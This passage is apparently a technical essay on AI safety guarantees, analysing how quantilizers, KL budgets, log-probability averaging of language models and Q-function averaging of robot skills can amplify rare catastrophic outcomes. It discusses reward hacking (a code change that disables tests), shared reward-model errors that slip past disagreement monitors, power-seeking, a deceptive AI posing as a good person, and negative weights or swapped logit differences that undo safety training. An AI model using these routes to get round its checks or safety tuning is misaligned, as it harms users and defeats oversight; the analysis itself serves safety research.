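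Engineers can estimate the cap by sampling from the first quantilizer and measuring the fraction a of samples that the second accepts. Then s = 0.1·a and the cap is 10/a. The cap is 100 if the second accepts one sample in ten, and 50,000 if it accepts one in 5,000.

The same factor appears in Carey's extended guarantee, which allows hidden rewards to be positive up to a constant c. If the base's expected hidden loss is at most k, a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 10k + 9c relative to its proxy score. Carey's proof also works for any policy whose probability ratio to the base is capped, so with independent proxies the product loses at most 100k + 99c. The c term grows because the product drops 99% of the base's behaviour.

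### Running one on the output of the other

In the series version, the second quantilizer uses the first one as its base. The agent takes the 10% of changes that pass the most tests, then keeps the shortest 10% of those. The second quantilizer's probabilities are at most 10 times the first's, which are at most 10 times the base's, so the second's are at most 100 times the base's. This holds however the two proxies are related.

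In the case where the product makes the catastrophe certain, the series gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The difference comes from the second proxy's cutoff. In the product, a change must be among the shortest tenth of all changes, and only the catastrophe is that short among those that pass the first proxy's cutoff. In the series, the second cutoff keeps the shortest tenth of the changes that passed the first, and most of those are ordinary changes of moderate length.

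This makes the second proxy's standard relative. If every change that passes many tests is long, the series still returns a long change, just one that is shorter than the others. The order of the proxies also matters, because the best-tested of the shortest changes can be quite different from the shortest of the best-tested. When the two proxies agree completely, the series is a 0.01-quantilizer, with a cap ten times worse than the product's.

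### A KL budget in series

Ratio caps multiply in a series, so an engineer can work out the total in advance. KL budgets don't behave this way.

Suppose a developer trains a policy in two rounds and limits each round to 0.08 nats from the policy before it. Trust-region methods such as SB-TRPO also reset the reference policy at every update. As with the rare-event policies earlier, the worst case raises the probability of E and otherwise copies the previous policy, so the exact rare-event ceiling applies to each round. The first round can raise the probability of E from one in a million to about 1%, and the second can raise it to about 7%. The final policy is then about 0.72 nats from the original base, although the two budgets add up to only 0.16. A single round limited to 0.16 nats from the original base could have raised the probability to only 1.8%.

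The second round adds more probability to E because the KL needed to raise a probability depends on where it starts. The first round has to multiply the probability by about 10,000, and the KL it uses grows with the logarithm of that factor. The second starts from the first round's policy, where E is already fairly common, so it only has to multiply the probability by seven. A third round could raise it to 19%.

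The two budgets alone do not limit the total. If the event starts with a probability of one in a trillion, the same two rounds can end about 1.15 nats from the original, and the distance grows without limit for rarer events. Measuring every round against the original base limits the total to 0.08 nats, however many rounds there are.

### When two proxies agree mainly on the catastrophe

If the proxies are independent, the product has a cap of 100, which may be tolerable. The cap is higher only if the proxies disagree about ordinary actions more often than chance would predict, and the result is then disastrous only if both still rate the catastrophic action highly.

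Proxies that reward opposing qualities fit this description. Honest changes that pass difficult tests tend to be long, but a change that switches off the checks is short and passes everything. Any exploit that avoids the trade-off will score well on both proxies, which is a reason to expect exploits to be overrepresented in the shared set.

Learned proxies can also share mistakes because developers train them on similar data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles of reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human judgement when developers train a language model. When they optimized outputs against one reward model, the score from another reward model trained on the same data did not improve. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs. Some kinds of reward hacking still occurred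 because every model in the ensemble had similar error patterns.

So the two conditions can occur together, because reward models can disagree about many of the outputs that one of them scores highly and still make the same errors. But the experiments combined scores rather than quantilizers, and we can't tell from them how small the shared set would be.

Shared errors alone don't raise the cap. Two nearly identical proxies share all their errors, but their accepted sets nearly coincide, so their product has a cap near 10. Multiplying policies therefore involves a trade-off. More varied proxies have fewer errors in common, so they are less likely to both accept E, but the set they both accept is also smaller, so E gets more probability if it is in that set.

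*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the errors that matter from those that don't. An error that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response wins. It doesn't affect a quantilizer either, since a quantilizer uses only the ranking. But if all the judges share an error that favours certain responses, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and monitoring how much they disagree doesn't reveal it. In the coding example, both proxies rank the catastrophe highly, so a monitor that looks for disputed changes would pass it.

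Power-seeking is a more general kind of behavior that both quantilizers might favor. Seizing resources, or handing the task to a powerful maximizer, helps with many goals, so it could score well on many proxies. MIRI's announcement argues that a quantilizer will be less likely to do such things if they are bizarre, and so improbable, under the base. Multiplying two quantilizers can remove that protection, because normalizing scales up the actions both select, however improbable they are under the base.

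A strict requirement can shrink the accepted set in the same way, even with one proxy. *The murderous shortcut* describes a toy agent that must place a Lego brick at each of N steps, next to a human operator. At each step, the agent's base policy places a normal brick or a wobbly one, each with probability 1/4, and does nothing about half the time. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. *The murderous shortcut* models training as conditioning on success, as a quantilizer does.

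If wobbly bricks are acceptable, the operator is safe until N reaches about 10²⁰. But if he will knock over any tower that contains a wobbly brick placed while he was alive, a plan that spares him has only one acceptable move at each step, while a plan that kills him early has two at nearly every step. This advantage doubles with each brick, and at 75 steps the agent kills him more than 99% of the time.

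The quantilizer's guarantee still holds here, but the base succeeds at the 75-step task only about once in 10⁴² attempts, so the ratio cap is about 10⁴², which is too large to rule anything out. The toy model shows that the risk depends on the share of successful plans that are catastrophic, and that this share can be large when the base almost never succeeds. The model isn't meant to be realistic about how agents choose plans.

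### Combining the proxies instead of the policies

An engineer who wants to use both proxies can avoid the shared-set problem by combining the scores before quantilizing. For example, the agent could score each change by the lower of its two percentile ranks and then sample from the top tenth of the base by that score. This is a single 0.1-quantilizer, and its guarantee holds for any proxy. Even if the catastrophe ranks first on the combined score, its probability is at most 1 in 100,000.

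The drawback is that some accepted changes will fall outside the top tenth on one proxy or both. When few changes are in the top tenth on both, the agent accepts weaker compromises, whereas the product would concentrate on those few. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles also combine scores first, although they then optimize the result in other ways.

### Cutting off the top

If the catastrophes are the actions with the very highest scores, one fix is to remove them. The LessWrong post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. One reply says that this is fine for a single decision if most of the risk comes from edge cases around the 99.99th percentile and a 99th-percentile action is good enough. The cutoff doesn't help with a task like curing cancer, where the useful actions are unlikely under the base.

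Trimming makes the guarantee slightly worse. The remaining band holds 9% of the base's probability, so the quantilizer can multiply an outcome's base probability by up to about 11 instead of 10. If a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a million, its probability under the trimmed quantilizer is zero if it falls in the top 1% and up to about 11 in a million if it falls inside the band. For the product of two trimmed quantilizers with independent proxies, the cap is about 123.

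Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where the bad actions are. A commenter on *Explained Simply* expects the lower band to contain bad actions too in most cases. The coding example supports this. Many honest changes also pass every test, so the catastrophe ties with them for the top score, and the quantilizer can order ties arbitrarily. Trimming the top 1% by test results would mostly remove honest changes.

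Another part of the question is why a quantilizer samples instead of always taking the 99th-percentile action. A policy that always takes one action has a ratio cap of one over that action's base probability, which leaves it open to the adversary in Taylor's proof. According to another reply, a designer who knew the distribution of the proxy's errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. But small mistakes about that distribution sometimes change the calculated percentile a lot, and a designer who knew the errors that well would have less need for a quantilizer.

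### When the base is not safe

All the probabilities above assume the base causes the catastrophe one time in a million. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a single quantilizer can cause it 1% of the time and a series of two can cause it 10% of the time. Adding a second quantilizer with the same base does not correct this error, whatever its proxy.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests getting a base in practice by prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out the task, then sampling 1/q answers and returning the best. This approximates a quantilizer and has the same cap. Ten draws, for example, can't make any answer more than ten times likelier. The model might write as someone who only believes they are good, or, with many draws, as a deceptive AI posing as a good human. The post concludes that quantilizing offers little advantage over the underlying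 model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Ten draws give only about 3.3 bits of selection, and each further bit requires doubling the number of draws, which also doubles the cap.

A reply defends the idea more narrowly, saying that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate people when the training distribution really is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expects unsafe training data to matter more than filtering's trade-off between power and safety. This seems right for small caps, because adding a second quantilizer in series multiplies the risk by ten, while an estimate of the base could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

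The guarantee requires a limit on the base's average cost and on hidden benefits, but not on individual costs. The claim in another reply that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper bound is therefore too strong as stated.

The prompt can also change the base. The post proposes asking for an "extremely capable" person to get better answers. If we treat the prompt as conditioning, it acts as an extra filter ahead of the quantilizer. Suppose one in a thousand of the original model's answers would fit the new description. A 0.1-quantilizer on top of the prompt can then make an answer up to 10 times as likely as it is under the prompted model, and up to 10,000 times as likely as under the original. Safety testing of the original model would have to allow for that larger factor.

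## Language models combined through their log-probabilities

Unlike quantilizers, language models almost never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so multiplying their probabilities reweights responses instead of intersecting sets. Developers combine models this way to avoid more training. Suppose a company has tuned one copy of a base model to be helpful and another to be harmless, and its customers want assistants that balance the two differently. Training a new model for each balance is expensive, so the company can run both models and combine their predictions instead.

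A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant shared by all tokens, so adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities. To combine models derived from the same base, a developer can add all of their logit changes to the base model's logits, or add the average of those changes.

### Adding both changes in full

Start from the base's log-probability and add what each tuned model changed:

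ln π0 + (ln π1 − ln π0) + (ln π2 − ln π0) = ln π1 + ln π2 − ln π0

After normalization, this is the full product, proportional to π1·π2/π0. If each tuned model is the optimal policy for its reward r_i under a KL penalty with coefficient β, it is proportional to π0·exp(r_i/β), and the product is proportional to π0·exp((r1 + r2)/β). This is the optimal policy for the sum of the two rewards under the same penalty.

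A small KL budget on each component gives almost no protection when models are combined this way. Suppose a harmful response E has a base probability of one in a million, and two tuned models each raise it to 1% but otherwise copy the base. Each is then about 0.08 nats from the base. Multiplying their probabilities and dividing by the base's gives E a weight of 0.01²/0.000001 = 100, while everything else has a weight of 0.99², or about 0.98. After normalization, the combined model gives E a probability of 99% and is about 13.6 nats from the base.

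The jump happens because each model multiplies the odds of E by about 10,000. The product therefore multiplies them by about 100 million, raising them from one in a million to about 100 to 1.

Tighter budgets only move the problem to rarer events. If each model raises E from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, each is 0.006 nats from the base, and their product gives E a probability of 50%. In general, if two models each raise an event's probability from p to √p, their product gives it a probability of about half. Each model's KL from the base is then roughly √p·(½·ln(1/p) − 1), which shrinks to zero as p does. For a one-in-a-trillion event it is about 0.000013 nats. So no positive budget on the components limits the KL of their full product. Capping each model's probability ratio to the base helps little more, because the product's ratio is at most M1·M2/Z, and Z = Σ π1·π2/π0 can be small, as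 it was for the quantilizers that shared few actions.

The product is harmless when the two changes are independent. If one model changes only the tone of a response, the other changes only its length, and tone and length are independent under the base, then the product makes both changes, Z equals 1, and the KLs add. Problems come from responses that both models make more likely.

Developers already use this arithmetic. Proxy-tuning fine-tunes a small model and adds the difference between its tuned and untuned logits to those of a large model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) shows, for a similar method, that adding α times the difference between two auxiliary models' logits (q's minus p's) to those of a model P gives a policy proportional to P·(q/p)^α, so α sets how much of the change to apply. Swapping the tuned and untuned small models reverses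 the sign of the difference and removes a behaviour instead of adding it. Some published jailbreaks use this to undo a large model's safety training.

### Averaging the changes

Multi-objective decoding applies each change at partial strength. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give each tuned model a weight w_i, with weights that sum to one, and add w_i·(ln π_i − ln π0) to the base's log-probability. The base then cancels:

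ln π0 + Σ w_i·(ln π_i − ln π0) = Σ w_i·ln π_i

Taking a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities gives their geometric average, proportional to Π π_i^(w_i), and the developer doesn't need to load the base. If the models are tilts of one base with the same β, the average is proportional to π0·exp(Σ w_i·r_i/β), which is the optimum for the weighted reward. The developer can then move between objectives by changing the weights, without retraining.

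The match needs the same β for every component. If the developer used a different β_i for each, the exponent becomes Σ w_i·r_i/β_i, so equal weights favour the model with the weaker penalty. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for methods that score candidate continuations. A scorer's influence is its weight times the spread of its scores, so *Swiss-Knife* rescales each scorer's output within the batch of candidates before applying the weights.

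Shi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared it with rewarded soups, which averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. Separate reward models scored the outputs. The table gives the results with equal weights, and its last column and random-choice row are simple averages of the paper's numbers.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
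|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Tuned for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| One of the three at random | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The headline 12.8% improvement over parameter averaging is a rise from 0.39 to 0.44. The improvement over picking one of the three models at random is smaller, and picking at random keeps every component's KL budget. The humour model alone scores higher than any combination. One likely reason is that averaging applies each change at a third of its strength, which keeps the result nearer the base but gives up some reward. When the weights favoured helpfulness, rewarded soups did better than multi-objective decoding, for example 1.27 against 1.19 at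 weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination beat the coding model by 7.9% to 33.3% on three reasoning and coding tests, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With roughly equal weights, the combination scored 21.95 on coding, below all three components, which scored between 26.2 and 41.68. On one reasoning test, the same combination scored 55.74, above all three. So a geometric average can perform better or worse than every one of its components.

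The weights can also be negative, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues combined a helpful model with a harmless one and lowered the harmless model's weight from 0 to −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combination gave enthusiastic advice on setting a house on fire. A user who can set the weights can therefore use a safety-tuned model to make the output more harmful. The full product π1·π2/π0 also has a negative weight, since its exponents are 1, 1 and −1. The guarantees below all require positive exponents.

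### An average that leaves the budget

Averaging fixes the problem in the first example. The two models there are identical, so their geometric average is the same model and E stays at 1%. This argument doesn't apply to models that disagree.

Suppose the base chooses response A or response B, each about half the time, and a harmful response C one time in a million. The first tuned model gives 99% to A and 1% to C, and the second gives 99% to B and 1% to C. Each has a KL divergence of about 0.77 nats from the base. With equal weights, the geometric average gives A and B each a weight of √(0.99 × 0) = 0, and gives C a weight of √(0.01 × 0.01) = 0.01. After normalization, C has probability 1, and the average has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base.

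Real models would give the unwanted response a small probability instead of zero. Let δ be the probability the first model gives to B and the second gives to A.

| δ | Normalizer Z | Probability of C | KL of the average from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 83% | 11.1 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.030 | 33% | 4.0 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 0.21 | 4.8% | 0.47 nats |

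The result also holds without exact zeros. In the last row, the average is 0.47 nats from the base and each component is 0.71 nats from it, yet the average makes C nearly five times as likely as either component does.

C wins because averaging the rewards leaves A and B with low rewards but not C. For δ of one in a million, and with rewards in units of β, the first model's reward is 0.7 for A, −13.1 for B and 9.2 for C. The second model's rewards for A and B are swapped. The averages are −6.2 for A and B and 9.2 for C, so C leads by 15.4. This is more than the 13.1 nats by which the base's log-probability for A or B exceeds C's. Each model alone kept C at 1% because one ordinary response had enough reward to keep most of the probability, but the other model gives that response a reward of −13.1.

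The average can make C more likely even if no component favours it. If each component left C's probability at one in a million and put nearly all the rest on its own preferred response, with δ still one in a million, the average would raise C's probability to 1 in 2,000.

Shi and colleagues prove that the response with the highest weight is the most likely one under the base among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. This doesn't exclude C, because no other response reaches its reward. Their decoder also takes the top-ranked token instead of sampling. If one token decides between A, B and C, and δ is 1 in 10,000, the decoder returns C every time, while sampling would return it a third of the time. Their tests scored between 200 and 2,000 prompts, so they wouldn't have found such a response if it were rare.

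### What the normalizer controls

Most of what goes wrong with averaging comes from dividing by Z = Σ Π π_i^(w_i). A geometric average of positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary average, so Z is at most 1. It equals 1 only when the components are identical. To interpret it, take the logarithm of the averaged policy g:

Σ w_i·ln( g(x)/π_i(x) ) = ln(1/Z)

This holds for every response x, so averaging over responses drawn from g gives ln(1/Z) = Σ w_i·KL(g‖π_i). The normalizer Z therefore measures how far g is from its components. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) also shows that g is the policy with the smallest weighted sum of divergences from the components, regardless of how the components were trained.

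Three limits follow, and all of them weaken as Z shrinks.

For an event E, the weights of its responses add up to at most the ordinary average of the components' probabilities. Dividing by Z gives

g(E) ≤ (1/Z) · Σ w_i·π_i(E)

In the example with zeros, this ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the limit is exact. Hölder's inequality lets us replace the ordinary average of the π_i(E) with a geometric average, which tightens the limit when one component is much safer than another.

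For ratio caps M_i, divide g by π0 and take logarithms:

ln M ≤ Σ w_i·ln M_i + ln(1/Z)

In the same example, each component has a cap of 10,000 and Z is 0.01, so the average has a cap of 1,000,000, which C reaches.

The KL limit takes one more step. Write t(x) for the geometric average of the ratios π_i/π0, and a(x) for their ordinary average, so that t ≤ a. Then

KL(g‖π0) = ln(1/Z) + (1/Z) · Σ π0·t·ln t

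If t is above 1, t·ln t is at most a·ln a. If t is below 1, t·ln t is negative, while a·ln a is never less than −1/e. Either way t·ln t ≤ a·ln a + 1/e. The function a·ln a is convex, so its average under π0 is at most the weighted average of the components' KLs. If each of those is at most ε,

KL(g‖π0) ≤ ln(1/Z) + (ε + 1/e)/Z

This bound is loose. With δ at 1%, it allows 6.8 nats, while the true value is 0.47 nats. It still shows that the KL of the average can't be large unless Z is small or ε is large.

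An engineer then needs to know when Z is small. For two components with equal weights, small budgets settle the question. Treat the square roots of a policy's probabilities as the coordinates of a vector of length one. The overlap of two policies, Σ √(π1·π2), is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it is also Z. A KL of at most ε from the base makes the overlap with the base at least exp(−ε/2). The angle between the two components is at most the sum of their angles to the base, so the double-angle formula gives

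Z ≥ 2·exp(−ε) − 1

With ε = 0.1, Z is at least 0.81, so the combined policy gives any event at most 1.24 times the components' average probability. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 4.7. At ε = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, there is no longer a bound, because one component can put all its probability on A and the other all of its on B. This is why the example above needed a larger budget, 0.77 nats. The budgets here cover whole responses, for which 0.69 nats is small. Cohen and colleagues, for example, allowed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

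A limit on the reward gives a second guarantee, which doesn't involve Z. If all rewards lie within a range R, so does their weighted average, and the averaged policy keeps the cap of exp(R/β) that each component has under a fixed penalty. With R/β = 5, the cap is about 148. For the full product the ranges add, and the cap becomes exp(10), or about 22,000. The range must limit how much the tuned model lowers a response's probability as well as how much it raises it. In the example, Z was small because the models lowered the probabilities of B and A.

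Averaging the log-probabilities of one tuned model π and the base π0 always keeps the KL within the tuned model's budget. Let π_a be proportional to π0·(π/π0)^a. The KL of π_a from the base increases with a, because its derivative is a times the variance of ln(π/π0) under π_a. So for a between 0 and 1, π_a is no further from the base than π is. Decoding-time realignment, which Shi and colleagues' framework covers, uses this formula to adjust a model's β after training. When a is above 1, the formula extrapolates past the tuned model and the KL exceeds the budget.

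Geometric averages also appear in training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the best policy for self-distillation with a KL penalty is a geometric average of the base model and many teachers, where each teacher is the base model given one correct answer as a demonstration. This average favors correct responses that resemble most of the demonstrations over those that resemble only a few. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through a graph, where several different routes were correct. The self-distilled model did well on single attempts, but extra attempts rarely solved new problems. It solved no problems on harder graphs with some easy routes removed. Sampling the demonstrations also introduces bias, so the averaging is only part of the cause.

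### The other direction of KL

The opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), behaves better under averaging. Machine-learning papers call it the forward KL, and call the usual KL(π‖π0) the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over what the base does, so it measures how much of the base's behaviour the new policy has abandoned. Substituting the definition of g gives

KL(π0‖g) = Σ w_i·KL(π0‖π_i) − ln(1/Z)

The subtracted term is never negative, so if every component has a forward KL of at most C, the geometric average does too. Disagreement between the components only lowers its forward KL.

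However, a forward budget only weakly limits rare events. If a policy gives E a probability P and otherwise copies a base that almost never causes E, the forward KL is about ln(1/(1−P)), however rare E was under the base. A forward budget of 0.1 nats therefore allows P to reach 9.5% whether E was a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-trillion event. A reverse budget of 0.1 nats allows about 1.2% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. A forward budget also allows behaviour that the base never shows.

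In the second row of the table, each component has a forward KL of 6.2 nats. The average has a forward KL of only 1.8 nats, because it splits its ordinary responses evenly between A and B, as the base does. It is much closer to the base than its components are by this measure, but its probability of causing C has risen from 1% to 83%.

The forward budget gives a lower bound on Z, because KL(π0‖g) can't be negative and the identity therefore implies Z ≥ exp(−C). Shi and colleagues use this to bound the loss when the components are not quite optimal. If each component's log-probabilities are within L of the optimal ones, the combination's loss is at most 2·exp(C)·L. They argue that C is small in practice because training penalizes divergence and developers stop training early. But the penalty is on the reverse KL, and a small reverse KL doesn't imply a small forward one. The components above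 have a reverse KL of 0.77 nats from the base and a forward KL of 6.2, which makes exp(C) about 500.

Limiting KL in both directions gives a guarantee that still holds after the models are combined. The forward budget keeps the normalizing constant Z above exp(−C), and the reverse budget limits each component's probability of E through the rare-event ceiling. The combined model's probability of E is then at most exp(C) times the components' average probability of E, for any number of components and any positive weights.

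Some developers replace the reverse KL penalty during training because it still lets a policy exploit the reward model's errors. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal policy for a family of penalties. For a forward KL penalty, Shi and colleagues use a different combination rule, averaging the reciprocals of the probabilities. This harmonic average penalizes disagreement between policies more than the geometric average does, and would give C more than 99.9% in the second row of the table.

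Another option is to add a chi-squared term, which averages the square of π/π0 − 1 over the base. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the base, a chi-squared budget of 1 limits its probability to about 1 in 1,000, while a KL budget of 1 nat allows 9.5%. This is an improvement for one policy, but if two policies each raise such an event to 1 in 1,000, their full product causes it half the time, as described earlier.

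### One token at a time

The formulas so far treat a response as a single choice. Computing Z for whole responses would require summing over every possible text, so decoders multiply the models' next-token probabilities and normalize at each token. Kurennoy and colleagues give a small example where this produces a different distribution. Two models give the same first-token probabilities, with 5/8 on the second of two branches. They also agree on the second token in the first branch, but strongly disagree in the second. The true geometric average gives each branch probability 1/2, because the later disagreement lowers the second branch's weight. The token-by-token decoder keeps 5/8 because it normalizes the first token without accounting for that disagreement.

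This difference can help or hurt safety. Suppose the models in the earlier example (with δ of one in a million) first choose between C and an ordinary opening, and then between A and B. They agree exactly on the first token, so the token-by-token decoder keeps C at 1%, while the true average gives it 83%.

Now suppose the models first choose between two openings, X and Y, each half the time. Everything after Y is harmless. After X, one model gives 99% probability to A and 1% to C, and the other gives 99% to B and 1% to C, so each model produces C 0.5% of the time. The decoder chooses X half the time and then always produces C, because C is the only continuation to which both models give any probability. It therefore produces C 50% of the time. The true average rarely starts with X and produces C about 1% of the time.

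The same bound covers both cases if we replace Z with ρ(x), the product of the normalizers at each token of response x. The decoder's probability for x is Π π_i(x)^(w_i)/ρ(x), so its probability of causing E is at most the components' average divided by the smallest ρ among the responses in E. In the first case ρ is 1 for C, and in the second it is 0.01. Unlike Z, ρ takes little compute, and the decoder can record it for every response. An engineer who also runs the base can compute the log-ratio of the decoder's probability to the base's for each sampled response, and the average of these log-ratios estimates the KL. Shi and colleagues could not measure the KL because their decoder doesn't sample.

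Kurennoy and colleagues use the recorded values to correct the decoder. Their method, a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, generates M responses and goes through them in order. It always switches to a response with a higher ρ than the current one, and switches to one with a lower ρ with probability equal to the lower ρ divided by the higher. They prove that the result is never further from the true average than the usual method of picking one of the M responses with probability proportional to ρ. On problems small enough to compute the error exactly, the first correction removed roughly 70% to 95% of it. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with response length.

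The correction improves agreement with the weighted reward, but that isn't always safer. With nine responses, it would raise the probability of C from 1% to about 8.6% in the first case and lower it from 50% to about 1.2% in the second. The increase couldn't be much larger, because the output is always one of the M responses, so no response can become more than M times as likely as it is under the uncorrected decoder.

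### Choosing among samples and changing the base

Some newer methods have a similar cap by design. In *Swiss-Knife*, a small model proposes seven candidate continuations at each step, adapters tuned for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness score them, and the method selects one by comparing them in pairs. However wrong the scores are, no candidate can become more than seven times as likely at that step as it is under the small model. The cap is relative only to that model, though, and it multiplies from step to step. Karmakar and colleagues report that *Swiss-Knife* balanced the three objectives best among six methods, with a combined score of 0.797 against 0.750 for the next best.

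*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) averages the logits of a specialized model with those of a small safety-tuned model for only the first six tokens of the response, then lets the specialized model continue alone. Any divergence from the specialized model has to come from those tokens, apart from the final choice among a few alternative responses. Six tokens were too few for one mathematics model, which began to refuse harmful requests and then complied, so the mixing had to continue for 20 tokens.

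*Merge and Guide* (2025) first merges models into a new base chosen to suit the user's preferences, then steers that base with a value model, which estimates the reward of continuing in a given direction. A KL budget on the steering would limit divergence from the merged base, not the original one, so the budgets of the two stages don't add.

Retraining on the weighted reward avoids combining policies, because it produces one policy with one KL penalty against the original base. Shi and colleagues found that retraining beat their method when balancing harmlessness against humour, but it took more compute. Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the weights with thresholds. Its algorithm maximizes one main reward while keeping the others above set levels, so developers don't have to translate a safety requirement into a weight.

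### Averaging model weights

Rewarded soups averages the parameters of the tuned models, which gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one component. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, this is the same as averaging their logits. Otherwise, the components' KL budgets don't limit the merged model's KL. For example, reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices in an attention layer leaves its outputs unchanged, because the signs cancel when the layer multiplies them. Averaging the original model with this copy makes both matrices zero, so the layer can no longer attend to particular tokens. The merged model then has a nonzero KL from the base, although both components have a KL of zero. When Shi and colleagues reversed the signs in the last two layers of one of two T5 models, merging did noticeably worse, while averaging the predictions was unaffected.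 They also prove that, under a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted reward isn't guaranteed to be a weighted average of the components' parameters. With ordinary tuned models, merging with equal weights gave a harmlessness score of 0.22, against 0.50 for averaging the predictions and 0.31 for choosing a component at random. When the harmless model's weight was −2 or lower, the merged model only repeated a single word. These scores don't measure how far a merged model is from the base, but an engineer can estimate that directly by sampling from the merged model and comparing it with the base.

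## Robot skills combined by averaging their Q-functions

A robot arm chooses a new motor command many times a second, so combining two of its skills is like combining two language models token by token. In both cases the combined policy is normalized at every step, and small losses of overlap add up. Haarnoja and colleagues combined skills this way on a real arm and proved a bound on how much reward the combined skill loses. The bound does not limit how far the combined skill moves from the base.

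### Soft Q-learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the most reward. The robot skills were trained with soft Q-learning, which adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, note that this bonus equals a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy, up to a constant. The base policy π0 therefore picks motor commands uniformly at random.

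The method learns a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward and entropy bonus after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The Q-function satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)], with V(s) = α·ln Σ exp( Q(s,a)/α )

where s′ is the next state and V is a smoothed maximum of Q over actions. The best policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), a tilt of the uniform base with Q in place of the reward.

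Staying close to random motor commands guarantees little safety, because a ratio cap would only limit hidden harm to a multiple of what a robot moving at random causes. But the base policy doesn't have to be uniform. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) write the objective with an explicit base π0, which could be a trusted controller. The derivations below hold for any base.

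### Averaging two skills

Suppose a robot has learned Q-functions Q1 and Q2 for two tasks and now needs a skill for the average of the two rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues use Q_avg = ½(Q1 + Q2) and a policy proportional to exp(Q_avg/α). In each state, this policy is the equal-weight geometric average of the two skills, with normalizer Z(s) = Σ_a √(π1(a|s)·π2(a|s)), which is also their overlap.

The first test was in simulation, with an arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. One skill had learned to push the cylinder to a vertical line and could leave it anywhere along that line. The other had learned the same for a horizontal line. The averaged skill pushed the cylinder to the point where the lines cross, even though one of its components never moved the cylinder close to that point. For three such crossings, the average distance from the target was 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15, compared with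 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for skills trained directly on the combined task. The spread between results was larger than these differences. Extracting the averaged skill took almost no time compared with training a new one.

One experiment on a real Sawyer arm combined a skill for stacking Lego blocks with a skill for avoiding a fixed obstacle. Each policy was run ten times with the obstacle in place.

| Policy | Successful stacks out of 10 |
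|---|---|
| Avoidance alone | 0 |
| Stacking alone | 3 |
| Averaged | 10 |

The stacking skill hit the obstacle every time, and the averaged skill never did. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The two skills were also easy to combine, because the avoidance skill was rewarded for moving towards the target block as well as for avoiding the obstacle.

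The cylinder experiment shows why averaging is useful and why it is hard to keep the combined skill within a KL budget. The combined skill reliably did something that one of its components almost never did. The engineers wanted that outcome, but nothing in the method distinguishes it from an unwanted outcome on which the two skills happen to overlap.

### The bound on lost reward

Q1 assumes that the robot will follow the first skill for the rest of the episode, and Q2 assumes that it will follow the second. The robot can't do both, so Q_avg is too optimistic. Haarnoja and colleagues prove how optimistic it can be. With α = 1, the true optimal Q-function for the averaged reward lies between Q_avg − C* and Q_avg, where

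C*(s,a) = γ·E[ D½(s′) + max over a′ of C*(s′,a′) ]

Here D½(s′) is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two skills in the next state. It equals −2·ln Σ √(π1·π2), or 2·ln(1/Z), so it grows as the skills overlap less. C* is the largest total divergence that an adversary could accumulate by steering the robot towards states where its skills disagree.

A second theorem shows that the averaged policy's value on the averaged reward falls short of the optimum by at most D*, which adds up C* over all the future states that the policy visits. The proof of the lemma only needs ln(1/Z) in each state, so the published bounds are twice as large as necessary.

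We can get a much tighter bound from the same algebra. Substituting the definitions of the two skills into Z gives

½(V1(s) + V2(s)) = V_avg(s) + α·ln(1/Z(s))

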